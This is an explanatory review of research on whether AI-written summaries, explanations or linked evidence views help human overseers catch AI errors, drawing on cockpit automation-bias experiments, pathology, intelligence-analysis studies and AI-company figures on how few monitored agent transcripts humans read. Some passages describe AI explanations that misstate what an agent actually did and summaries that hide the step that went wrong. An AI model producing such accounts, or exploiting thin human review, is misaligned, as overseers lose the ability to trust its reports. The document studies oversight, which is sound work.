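# Do AI-written summaries or explorable evidence views make human overseers better judges?

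## What overseers are shown and how their judgment is measured

In human oversight of AI, an *overseer* decides whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable before anyone relies on it. The overseer might be a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis, or an engineer reading the record of what a coding system did overnight. Overseers rarely see everything the system read or did. Software selects and shortens the material first, and increasingly another AI model writes the account that the overseer reads. Researchers have tested how this affects people's judgment in settings from cockpits to web browsers, using many different displays and scoring methods.

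### Why overseers see a selection

AI companies filter and summarize what overseers see mainly because there is too much activity for people to read, even if the companies hired more reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, one or two in every thousand. After further automated filtering and summarizing, people read about 50 of them, which is at most 0.0001% of the activity. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went forward for review.

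*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes the same problem in a personal task. A user asks a web agent, an AI system that operates a browser, for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent sets the student filter, sorts by price and returns an address, but it has searched in Highland Park, a different city. The answer looks fine, and the only sign of the error is the location box at the top of a page the user never saw.

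The user could read the whole *trace*, the record of the agent's steps with its actions, stated reasons and screenshots, but most steps don help them check the answer. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 traces by hand and found an average of 12.26 steps per task, of which 3.09 contained information needed to check the answer. The rest were scrolling, loading homepages and dead ends. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a list of steps detailed enough to expose the errors is too long to read, while a summary of the general process can hide the step that went wrong.

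### The formats

The *full source*, meaning the whole article, contract or trace, is at one end of the range of what overseers are shown. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on judging AI-generated answers, let one group open the entire article as a PDF with zoom and search. The full source leaves nothing out, but testing an output against it takes a lot of time and effort.

*Retrieved passages* are excerpts that a search system or a model selects from the source and shows in the original wording. The wording is reliable, but the system or model may select passages poorly. In the apartment case, the passages could easily include the cheapest listing but omit the location box.

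An *AI-written summary* is a model's shortened account of source material, and it need not argue for any verdict. "The agent applied the student filter and sorted the results by price" would be a true and neutral summary of the Detroit search, but it would not help an overseer catch the mistake.

An *AI explanation* gives reasons for a particular answer or verdict, for example that an apartment is the cheapest because the agent sorted by price and this listing came first. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can write a fluent explanation that does not match what happened, such as describing a successful search when the agent never applied the right filters.

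A *bare verdict with confidence* gives the overseer an answer and a confidence level, such as "92% sure", but no reasons, so the overseer can either trust the number or redo the work.

Finally, an *interface that links claims to sources* lets the overseer go from a claim to the part of the source that supports it. It is one kind of *evidence view*, a display of source material such as passages, documents, screenshots or logs. An evidence view is *explorable* if the overseer can choose what to open. Links vary in quality. For example, a link to a listings site may open the default page, without the filters and sort order the agent used, so the overseer has to rebuild the search before checking the claim.

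### Three differences between them

These formats differ in how much material they leave out, whether the text takes a side, and whether the overseer can open the sources.

| Format | Material left out | Stance | Access to sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full source | None | None added | Complete |
| Retrieved passages | Most | None added, though the selection can favour a side | The excerpts only, unless linked |
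| AI-written summary | Most | Neutral, if done well | None, unless linked |
| AI explanation | Most | Argues for one answer | None, unless linked |
| Bare verdict with confidence | Nearly all | Gives an answer without arguing | None |
| Interface linking claims to sources | Depends on the design | Either | On demand |

The AI's stance alone can strongly affect how people judge its advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer, one that offered analysis without a direct recommendation, and one that played devil's advocate. With the recommender, people rejected good advice less often and accepted bad advice more often. The devil's advocate had the opposite effect. When the AI performed poorly, the analyser reduced both kinds of mistake.

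Suppose researchers give one group a twenty-page file and another a one-paragraph AI explanation, and the second group catches fewer errors. The paragraph may have left out the page that mattered, its argument may have led people to the wrong answer, or people may have had doubts but no way to follow them up. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they changed length, stance and access to the sources all at once. To separate length from stance, they would need four groups (long and neutral, long and argued, short and neutral, short and argued), all with the same access to the sources. Even then the separation would be imperfect, because shortening a document requires deciding what is important in it, and a summary with no explicit verdict can still favor one answer.

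### Counting hits and misses

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection task, a framework psychologists use for situations where someone must pick out a signal from noise. Here the wrong outputs are the signal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same idea to monitoring, and lists among the preconditions for success that the overseer can notice the relevant cues at all. An overseer can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one, so there are two rates to report:

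- Error detection rate = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs
- False rejection rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Many studies report a third number instead:

- Overall accuracy = (wrong outputs rejected + right outputs accepted) ÷ all outputs

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. One accepts everything. The other checks each output, catches 8 of the 10 errors, and wrongly rejects 10 good outputs.

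| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Good outputs rejected, of 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Error detection rate | 0% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 88% |

On accuracy the first reviewer wins, despite doing nothing that a rubber stamp could not do. The trouble is that right outputs make up nine tenths of the total, so they dominate the score. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

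accuracy = *p* × error detection rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false rejection rate).

The reviewers' accuracy scores depend on *p*, even if their behavior stays the same. When half the outputs are wrong, the checker scores 84% and the rubber stamp 50%, but when 1% are wrong, they score 89% and 99%. Their scores are equal when about 12% of outputs are wrong. This matters for reading experiments because researchers usually include far more errors than an overseer would meet at work. Zhang and colleagues, for example, made four of their eight test answers wrong. Including that many errors is sensible, since there would otherwise be hardly any to count, but the resulting accuracy figure applies only to that mix of right and wrong answers.

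The checker misses 8 fewer errors than the other reviewer but makes 10 more false rejections. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the checker is therefore preferable if a missed error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a false rejection. That condition seems easy to meet in most serious uses of AI.

The error detection rate can also mislead when reported alone, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. When errors are rare, even a modest false rejection rate creates a lot of work. With 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, the checker from the example would catch 8 and reject 110 good outputs, so only about 7% of the rejected outputs would contain errors.

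### Reliance on the AI

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, more often than one would without the aid. It therefore needs a comparison:

- Overreliance = share of wrong outputs accepted with the aid − share accepted without it

If overseers accept 30% of wrong answers when they have only the source documents, and 45% when they also have an AI explanation, the explanation has added 15 percentage points of overreliance. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right:

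- Underreliance = right outputs rejected or ignored ÷ all right outputs

When the overseer can only accept or reject, this equals the false rejection rate. The two differ when people write their own answers and can ignore the AI.

Many papers define overreliance more loosely, counting every wrong output that a person accepts, with no comparison. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

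The weakness of the looser count is that a person who agrees with a wrong answer may have held it already. Most of the 22 studies avoid this problem by having people answer alone, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the cases that are informative under this design. If the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, switching is overreliance and keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance. If the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the original answer is a mistake. Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start show nothing about reliance.

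Having people answer before they see the AI's output is neat, but it doesn't look much like oversight, where people normally see the output first. Answering first may also change how people judge. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

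How often people follow the AI is a poor measure of their judgment. Two reviewers could each accept 90 of the 100 outputs in the earlier example and still differ in accuracy. One who rejects the 10 wrong outputs scores 100%, while one who rejects 10 good ones scores 80%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that each level of reliance allows a range of accuracies, and that the range is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The two kinds of loss need different remedies, since a warning label might make people more sceptical of every answer but will not help them see which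 one is wrong.

### Automation bias and calibration

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The idea goes back to research on pilots and cockpit aids. The bias leads people to miss problems because the aid did not flag them (*errors of omission*) and to act on the aid's advice when it is wrong (*errors of commission*).

- Omission rate = problems missed when the aid stays silent ÷ all problems the aid fails to flag
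- Commission rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

As with overreliance, errors of omission and commission are informative about the aid only when compared with the results of people working without it. A summary that leaves out the location box can lead to omission, and an explanation that argues for the wrong apartment can lead to commission. Effort also plays a part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

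*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. Researchers sort judgments by stated confidence and take the difference at each level:

- Calibration gap = average confidence − share of judgments that are correct

An overseer who reports 90% confidence on 50 judgments and gets 35 of them right (70%) is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration needs to be measured separately at each confidence level, because overconfidence on hard cases can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones in a single average. A well-calibrated overseer can still be useless. The reviewer who accepted all 100 outputs could have reported 90% confidence every time and been perfectly calibrated without catching a single error.

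### Why trust ratings are no substitute

It is much easier to ask people whether they trust a display, or which of two they prefer, than to measure their judgment, but their answers are a poor guide to how well they judge. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the attitude of trust, and notes that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) even relied on AI more than on human experts, although they trusted the experts more.

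Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its answers either by listing the ingredients it had recognized or by showing four similar plates. Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and trusted them more (65%). Yet when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so measuring only accuracy and preference would have favored the display that was worse for catching errors.

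Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that it measures trust and distrust as separate factors, although its design assumes a single one. Ratings can still show whether people would be willing to use a tool, but to find out whether it helps them catch errors, researchers have to test them on material that contains errors.

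## Pilots given a status report or a recommended action

Aviation researchers were testing people with aids that contained planted errors long before language models existed. Cockpit computers could detect a fault and propose a response, and designers had to decide how much of this to show pilots. A *status display* shows what is happening, such as ice building up on the wing, while a *command display* shows what to do about it. Crocoll and Coury were among the first to compare the two, in 1990.

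Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated landing approaches in which the aircraft ran into ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which reported the icing, nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and nine had neither. Both displays helped when the icing system was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The loss was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With only nine pilots per group, the size of the loss is uncertain. The status display did harm even though it recommended nothing, presumably because a pilot who is misinformed about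 the ice will respond to the wrong problem.

### A bad route with all the weather data open

An overseer who doubts a recommendation can check it, provided the evidence is there to open. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots that opportunity. The pilots had to plan detours around storms, and all of them could open the same maps of radar, winds, fronts and turbulence. They used three versions of the software, ten pilots to each:

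- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- The second version added a search tool. The pilot set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them.
- The third version had both tools, and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers deliberately picked weather that the software would handle badly. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might well have merged. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, compared with three who had the search tool and four who got the automatic suggestion.

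A difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be chance. The pilots' reasoning, spoken aloud as they worked, is more informative. Nine of the ten who saw the automatic suggestion also worked out a quite different detour in detail, more than in either other group, so they were not accepting the computer's route blindly. But several of them looked at the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and dropped it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this, because it doesn't explain what in the design misled the pilots.

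Another case, a flight out of Portland, better illustrates the mechanism. Pilots who sketched had to zoom in to choose each leg, which let them see how close the shortest detour came to the storm. Six of the ten chose a wider detour. In each of the other two groups, nine of ten took the computer's tighter route, often after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but only the pilots who sketched had to look closely at the area where the forecast mattered.

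Sketching also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketching pilots turned south into headwinds, which added about eight minutes and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 went north, where the winds were better. Any explorable evidence view has this problem, because the overseer has to know which evidence to open.

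The timing of the suggestion may also matter. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported results from 27 airline dispatchers alongside the 30 pilots. A suggestion that came early in a person's own evaluation could affect how they understood the situation, as well as which route they chose.

### Wrong prompts beside correct gauges

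Layton's pilots had to weigh uncertain forecasts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) set a much easier test, in which the evidence was always correct and on the screen. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

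Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made students far worse at noticing what it missed, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. Yet their overall score was higher, because the aid was right most of the time.

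Students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they guessed that it caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors very well. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system displayed a false engine-fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire and they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. In a cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots describing their decisions were also likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so asking reviewers what they checked is a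 poor way to find out.

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who did a similar task alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Telling students that they *must* verify didn't reliably help either. Teaching them about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them did help. Students with that training still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, and the training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

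Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Four stages of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a way of classifying such aids by the part of the work they take over. Medicine gives a convenient example of the four stages:

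1. *Acquiring information*: software draws attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms.
2. *Analyzing it*: software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. *Choosing*: software recommends a treatment.
4. *Acting*: an infusion pump delivers the drug.

Each stage can be more or less automated. At the choosing stage, for example, software might list several options, recommend one, or act unless a person objects. A status display belongs to the second stage and a command display to the third. Retrieved passages, AI-written summaries, AI verdicts and agents that act correspond roughly to the four stages, in that order. Researchers have since applied the scheme to answers that AI extracts from articles.

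A pooled analysis of eighteen experiments, mostly in simulated control tasks, found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after the automation broke down. The average rank correlations were 0.51 and −0.34, on a scale where 1 means performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 means it worsens with every step. People with more automation also tended to have a poorer grasp of what the system was doing. The harm was most likely to appear between the second and third stages, when software went from analyzing information to selecting an action.

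That fits the icing experiment, but in the pooled analysis "failure" meant only that the automation stopped working and the operator had to take over by hand. An overseer of a language model more often faces a system that keeps running and produces a wrong answer. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that such experiments can be used to predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is a reason not to treat the boundary between the second and third stages as a design rule, but it doesn't invalidate the individual results.

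### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that both kinds of error come largely from how people allocate attention. Operators usually have several things to watch, and when an aid is nearly always right, they have reason to watch something else. They are then not looking at the gauge when the aid misses a problem.

Operators may follow a wrong instruction because they act before checking all the relevant readings, or because they discount the one that contradicts the aid. Experiments also suggest that people may look at the contradictory reading but fail to take it in. This is more plausible given the pilots who remembered nonexistent cues.

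The attention account doesn't fully fit the results from Skitka's students. If the aid had freed their attention for other work, they should have steered better than students without it, but they didn't, and they reported just as much effort. Layton's pilots are harder to explain this way, because many of them looked at plenty of data and still judged the suggested route too leniently. Attention probably explains much of why people miss events, but less of how they weigh a recommendation against an alternative.

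### Pathologists and an AI estimate

More recent experiments have found similar errors among medical specialists. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI estimate beside each one. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

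The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI moved an expert across the 25% mark, the minimum for a common kind of DNA sequencing. In 560 judgments made with the AI, experts moved from the right side to the wrong side 38 times in line with a wrong AI estimate, and from wrong to right 29 times in line with a correct one. So the AI had no clear benefit at the threshold, where the estimate affects a decision.

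Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher as a share of the AI's errors. But some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. Estimates of this kind are known to vary widely, and no group judged the images a second time without the AI to show how much experts change their minds unprompted.

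Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the countdown made the resulting estimates worse, raising their average error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. Experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in the judgments where they felt most confident. An overseer's confidence in an AI-assisted judgment may therefore partly reflect the AI's influence.

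### From cockpits to generated text

The status display is the closest parallel to an AI-written summary, and pilots with a wrong status display did worse than pilots with no aid. Removing the verdict from a model's text should therefore reduce the danger without eliminating it. Readers of a summary that leaves out a problem may be worse off than the students were when the aid failed to report one, because the students could always see the gauges. A standard notice to check important information looks a lot like the "Verify" prompt, which had no effect.

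The error rates don't carry over to overseeing AI. A student could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge that was certain to be right. An overseer may need half an hour to check a summary against a contract or a trace, and that source may be ambiguous. The extra effort should make people check less. But most overseers don't have to steer an aircraft while they check, and some can take as long as they need.

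The distinction between status and command is also much clearer in a cockpit than in an AI-written summary. "Ice on the wing" is a report and "increase power" is an instruction, but a summary without a verdict can still favor one. A language model can also give paragraphs of reasons for a recommendation, and those reasons might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. The cockpit experiments didn't compare recommendations with and without a written argument, so they don't show which happens. The pathologists saw example images meant to explain the AI's estimate, along with the cells it had detected, but they all saw the same display, so their results don't show whether the extra material helped.

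## Intelligence analysts searching large document collections

Intelligence analysts often have to search thousands of reports, some of them wrong or out of date, to find their evidence, whereas Skitka's students could read theirs from gauges. Anyone checking an AI-written summary of a large collection faces a similar search.

### From documents to hypotheses

In 2005 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center published a model of how analysts work. It describes *sensemaking*, which means gathering scattered evidence and fitting it into an account that explains it. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, restates the model alongside interviews with ten analysts. It has five steps:

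1. *Search and filter.* The analyst searches the sources and puts anything that looks relevant into a "shoebox".
2. *Read and extract.* The analyst reads what is in the shoebox and copies useful passages into an evidence file.
3. *Organize.* The analyst arranges the evidence, for example as a timeline or a chart of who has met whom.
4. *Build a case.* The analyst develops hypotheses and compares them with the evidence.
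5. *Present.* The analyst writes a report or gives a briefing.

Searching, reading and extracting information make up the *foraging loop*, and developing an explanation that fits the evidence is the *sensemaking loop*. Analysts repeat both loops many times, working from evidence to explanation (bottom-up) and from explanation back to evidence (top-down). For example, an analyst who finds the same address in two reports might suspect that two suspects know each other, then go back to look for payments between them.

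When a language model summarizes a collection, it does the first three steps and often the fourth, so the reader starts at the end of the process. A reader who doubts a claim has to work backwards to find what evidence supports it, which document it came from, and whether the model overlooked another document that contradicts it. A summary without links doesn't help with this. An explorable evidence view can, though the reader still has to doubt the claim first. It can also help people who are working forwards choose what to read.

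### An exploded rocket and 2,000 documents

Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, asked ten professional analysts to brief them on when and why the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost and what the immediate effects were. The rocket exploded shortly after launch on June 4, 1996, because engineers had reused software from a slower rocket. The software could not store the new rocket's horizontal speed, so both guidance units shut down, and the main computer then processed their diagnostic messages as flight data.

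The database held about 2,000 articles and reports, of which only about 5% were completely irrelevant. Analysts could search by keyword and open documents from a list of titles and dates. Each session was scheduled for three to four hours. The researchers picked out nine documents as the best. These were detailed accounts from credible sources, including the official inquiry report and articles published after it.

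Patterson and colleagues dropped two analysts from the results, because one investigated the wrong satellite failure and the other relied on a printer that wasn't working. The remaining eight spent 24 to 96 minutes on the task and read 4 to 29 documents. All of them missed some of the nine best documents, and only four of the eight based their briefings at least partly on one or more of the nine.

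| Average per analyst, unless stated | Relied on a best document | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents read | 22 | 7 |
| Best documents opened, of 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Years of experience | 10.5 | 11 |
| Inaccurate statements, group total | 0 or 1 | 6 |

Patterson and colleagues list one error for the better group in one place and none in another. Both groups covered about the same number of the 20 scored facts, so the better group didn't avoid errors by leaving more out.

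Analysts had less trouble searching for documents than choosing which ones to open. One analyst's query returned eight of the nine best documents, but none of the twelve he opened were among those eight. Titles were a poor guide. "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the best articles, while "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a one-paragraph abstract. Readers of an AI-written summary would have much the same problem choosing which of its listed sources to open.

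### How the errors got in

Some errors came from reasonable assumptions. One analyst said insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it usually does, but these were uninsured.

Other errors came from mistakes in the articles. Two analysts read the same two contradictory articles, one of which wrongly said that the guidance units had reset themselves. One analyst noticed that this article conflicted with the later one in *Aviation Week* and correctly preferred the later account. The other was thinking about a different question while reading the second article, and repeated the mistake. This analyst was "very confident" in the briefing because "everybody agrees", although it contained three of the six errors.

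The hardest errors to catch came from information that had been correct when it was published. Early articles reported that the satellites' scientific program was over, but its managers later decided to rebuild all four satellites. Checking a second source does little to catch such errors, since two independent articles from the same week will probably agree. When the analysts explained how confident they were, none mentioned whether they might have missed an update.

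One analyst blamed a mechanical fault, even though he had opened an article, mainly about the next launch, that mentioned the software failure. He rated his confidence at only 3 out of 5, and when the researchers asked him to show how he would raise it, he read further and corrected himself. As he read, he lost track of whether one article was new to him. He had already opened it twice, and could easily have counted it as a second source.

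The *analysis of competing hypotheses* is a method meant to prevent some of this. Analysts draw up a table comparing the evidence with each hypothesis, then try to disprove each hypothesis instead of confirming a favorite. Pirolli describes an experiment by Cheikes and colleagues in which everyone showed some bias towards their existing view, but people using a paper version of the method distorted the evidence less. The benefit was smaller for experts. A computer version built at Pirolli's laboratory did not lead people to consider more evidence or hypotheses than they did by hand. With a later version for group work, teams whose members started with different views showed less bias than like-minded teams, but did no better than people working alone.

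### Did reading more help?

Patterson and colleagues attribute the better group's results mainly to persistence, and they rightly treat their statistics as only suggestive. Three analysts made all six errors in the table's right-hand column. Even if errors were unrelated to the documents people relied on, all three analysts would fall in that column by chance about one time in fourteen.

Another explanation is that the age of the articles may have mattered more than how many each analyst read, though with eight people it's impossible to say. The same three analysts were the only ones who typed "1996" as a search term, which favored articles from the year of the accident. Between 14% and 27% of their search results dated from after 1996, compared with 33% to 44% for the four others whose results the researchers dated. At least three of the six errors came from articles written before the official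 inquiry reported. The one analyst in the weaker group who made no errors had read none of the best documents, but he hadn't searched for "1996" either. He was also careful to attribute his claims, using phrases like "it was reported that".

### Paper, search and linked views

Patterson's analysts had only titles and dates to guide them. In *How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?*, Kang, Görg and Stasko tested a much richer display called Jigsaw, which Görg and Stasko had helped develop. Jigsaw finds the people, places and organizations in a set of documents and shows how they are connected. A user can click on a name in a list or diagram, see which other names appear in the same documents, and open those documents.

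The researchers gave 16 graduate students 50 short intelligence reports and 90 minutes to find a fictional terrorist plot to attack US airports with surface-to-air missiles. Twenty-three of the reports were relevant. Four students worked in each of four settings. Two graders, who did not know whose work they were marking, gave a point for each correct person, event or place and subtracted a point for each wrong one. They also rated the students' written accounts of the plot, and the two marks counted equally towards a score out of 100.

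| Setting | Individual scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 23, 24, 65, 87 | 50 |
| Text files with keyword search | 29, 42, 62, 67 | 50 |
| Names highlighted in the text, with keyword search | 15, 29, 52, 81 | 44 |
| Full Jigsaw | 58, 75, 90, 95 | 80 |

Highlighting names and adding search worked no better than paper, so the benefit seems to come from the linked views. But some of it may come from training, because the students with full Jigsaw watched a training video three days earlier and trained for another 30 minutes on the day.

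Kang and colleagues didn't look for statistical significance and doubted that such a small sample could show it. The scores are slightly stronger evidence than that suggests. Of the 1,820 ways to pick four of the 16 students, only 31 (1.7%) give an average as high as the Jigsaw group's. The evidence is weaker when Jigsaw is compared only with paper. A random split of those eight students would do as well for Jigsaw about 9% of the time, and the best student with paper outscored two of the four with Jigsaw. It is therefore fairly likely that Jigsaw, together with its training, helped with this puzzle. However, the 30-point advantage is a very rough estimate, and one puzzle can't show whether the tool would help with others.

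The two best Jigsaw students opened only 31 and 23 of the 50 reports, while everyone using paper or plain text files went through all 50. But in the rocket simulation, the better analysts read more. Part of the difference is that a student can read 50 paragraphs in 90 minutes, while nobody could read 2,000 articles in an afternoon. The Jigsaw students also had better clues about which reports to open. Skipping documents without such clues looks riskier. One student who had only highlighting and search also opened 31 reports and scored 15, the lowest score.

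From their observations and video recordings, Kang and colleagues identified four strategies:

- Four students found a clue and followed it from document to document. They averaged 77.
- Six skimmed everything for an overview, then narrowed down to the relevant reports and read those closely. They averaged 63.
- Three read each report in detail from the start, and averaged 35.
- Three began with keywords they thought likely to matter, and averaged 34.

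Two of the four students who followed a trail used Jigsaw, which makes that strategy easy. The tool may have raised their scores by encouraging a good strategy, or they might have done well anyway. For each strategy that Jigsaw students used, they scored higher than the average of the other students who used the same strategy, but each comparison includes only one or two Jigsaw students.

Practicing analysts may not want to work this way. Chin, Kuchar and Wolf (2009), in *Exploring the Analytical Processes of Intelligence Analysts*, gave five of them a fictional case in electronic form, and all five printed it out. One laid the pages in a circle around her on the floor and drew a diagram of how they were related. Another copied key facts into a spreadsheet and changed the categories as themes emerged. The analysts also kept the original documents in case they needed to recheck them. Jigsaw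 does some of this organizing automatically, and a language model could do nearly all of it. That would save time, but analysts might notice less, as Layton's pilots seemed to when the computer drew their routes. Chin and colleagues observed analysts but did not test whether they notice less when software organizes the evidence.

Neither Patterson's analysts nor Kang's students had an AI's answer to accept or reject. The studies measured how well people investigate, which an overseer has to do when checking a summary, but not how often they detect errors. A person who already has a fluent summary might also explore less.

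### Language models on the same kind of puzzle

Researchers have since given similar sets of documents to language models. They graded what the models wrote but did not test whether reading it improved anyone's judgment.

Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, compared GPT-4 with novice crowd workers from an earlier study on a ten-document terrorism puzzle. The crowd workers extracted 17 key facts in full but found only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When asked to develop hypotheses directly, GPT-4 covered 10 hypotheses, six in full, but mentioned only six key facts, none completely. When the researchers made it work step by step, it covered nine facts, five in full, but only three hypotheses.

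A narrative with many hypotheses and few facts is hard to check. Li and colleagues give the example of a suspect who deposited checks drawn on another man's account at a particular bank. One shortened version mentions only "financial ties" between the two, which is accurate, but anyone trying to verify it wouldn't know which record to look for.

Analysts can organize documents on a digital whiteboard by grouping them, highlighting names and adding notes. In *Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (2024), Tang, Krokos and colleagues converted such a whiteboard to text and gave it to GPT-4o to help it summarize documents describing three planned attacks. GPT-4o then scored the resulting reports on who, when, where and what.

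| What GPT-4o received | Overall score | Score for "when" |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 documents | 34.4% | 27% |
| Only the relevant documents | 45.5% | 19% |
| Relevant documents, grouped | 65.2% | 77% |
| The same, with named groups | 75.9% | 19% |
| The same, with highlights and notes as well | 84.2% | 24% |

People in an earlier study of the same puzzle averaged 58%, but the comparison is unfair to them because Tang and colleagues built the whiteboard from the answer key. The experiment shows that GPT-4o wrote much better reports when someone had already worked out which documents mattered and how they fitted together. It doesn't show whether an analyst could produce such a whiteboard or how long that would take.

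The best reports also had a serious weakness that the overall score doesn't show. They were nearly perfect on who, where and what, but they did badly on when, much worse than reports based on unnamed groups. An overseer reading one would have had little reason to suspect the dates in particular. The scoring also didn't cover sourcing and argument, which intelligence agencies assess in finished reports.

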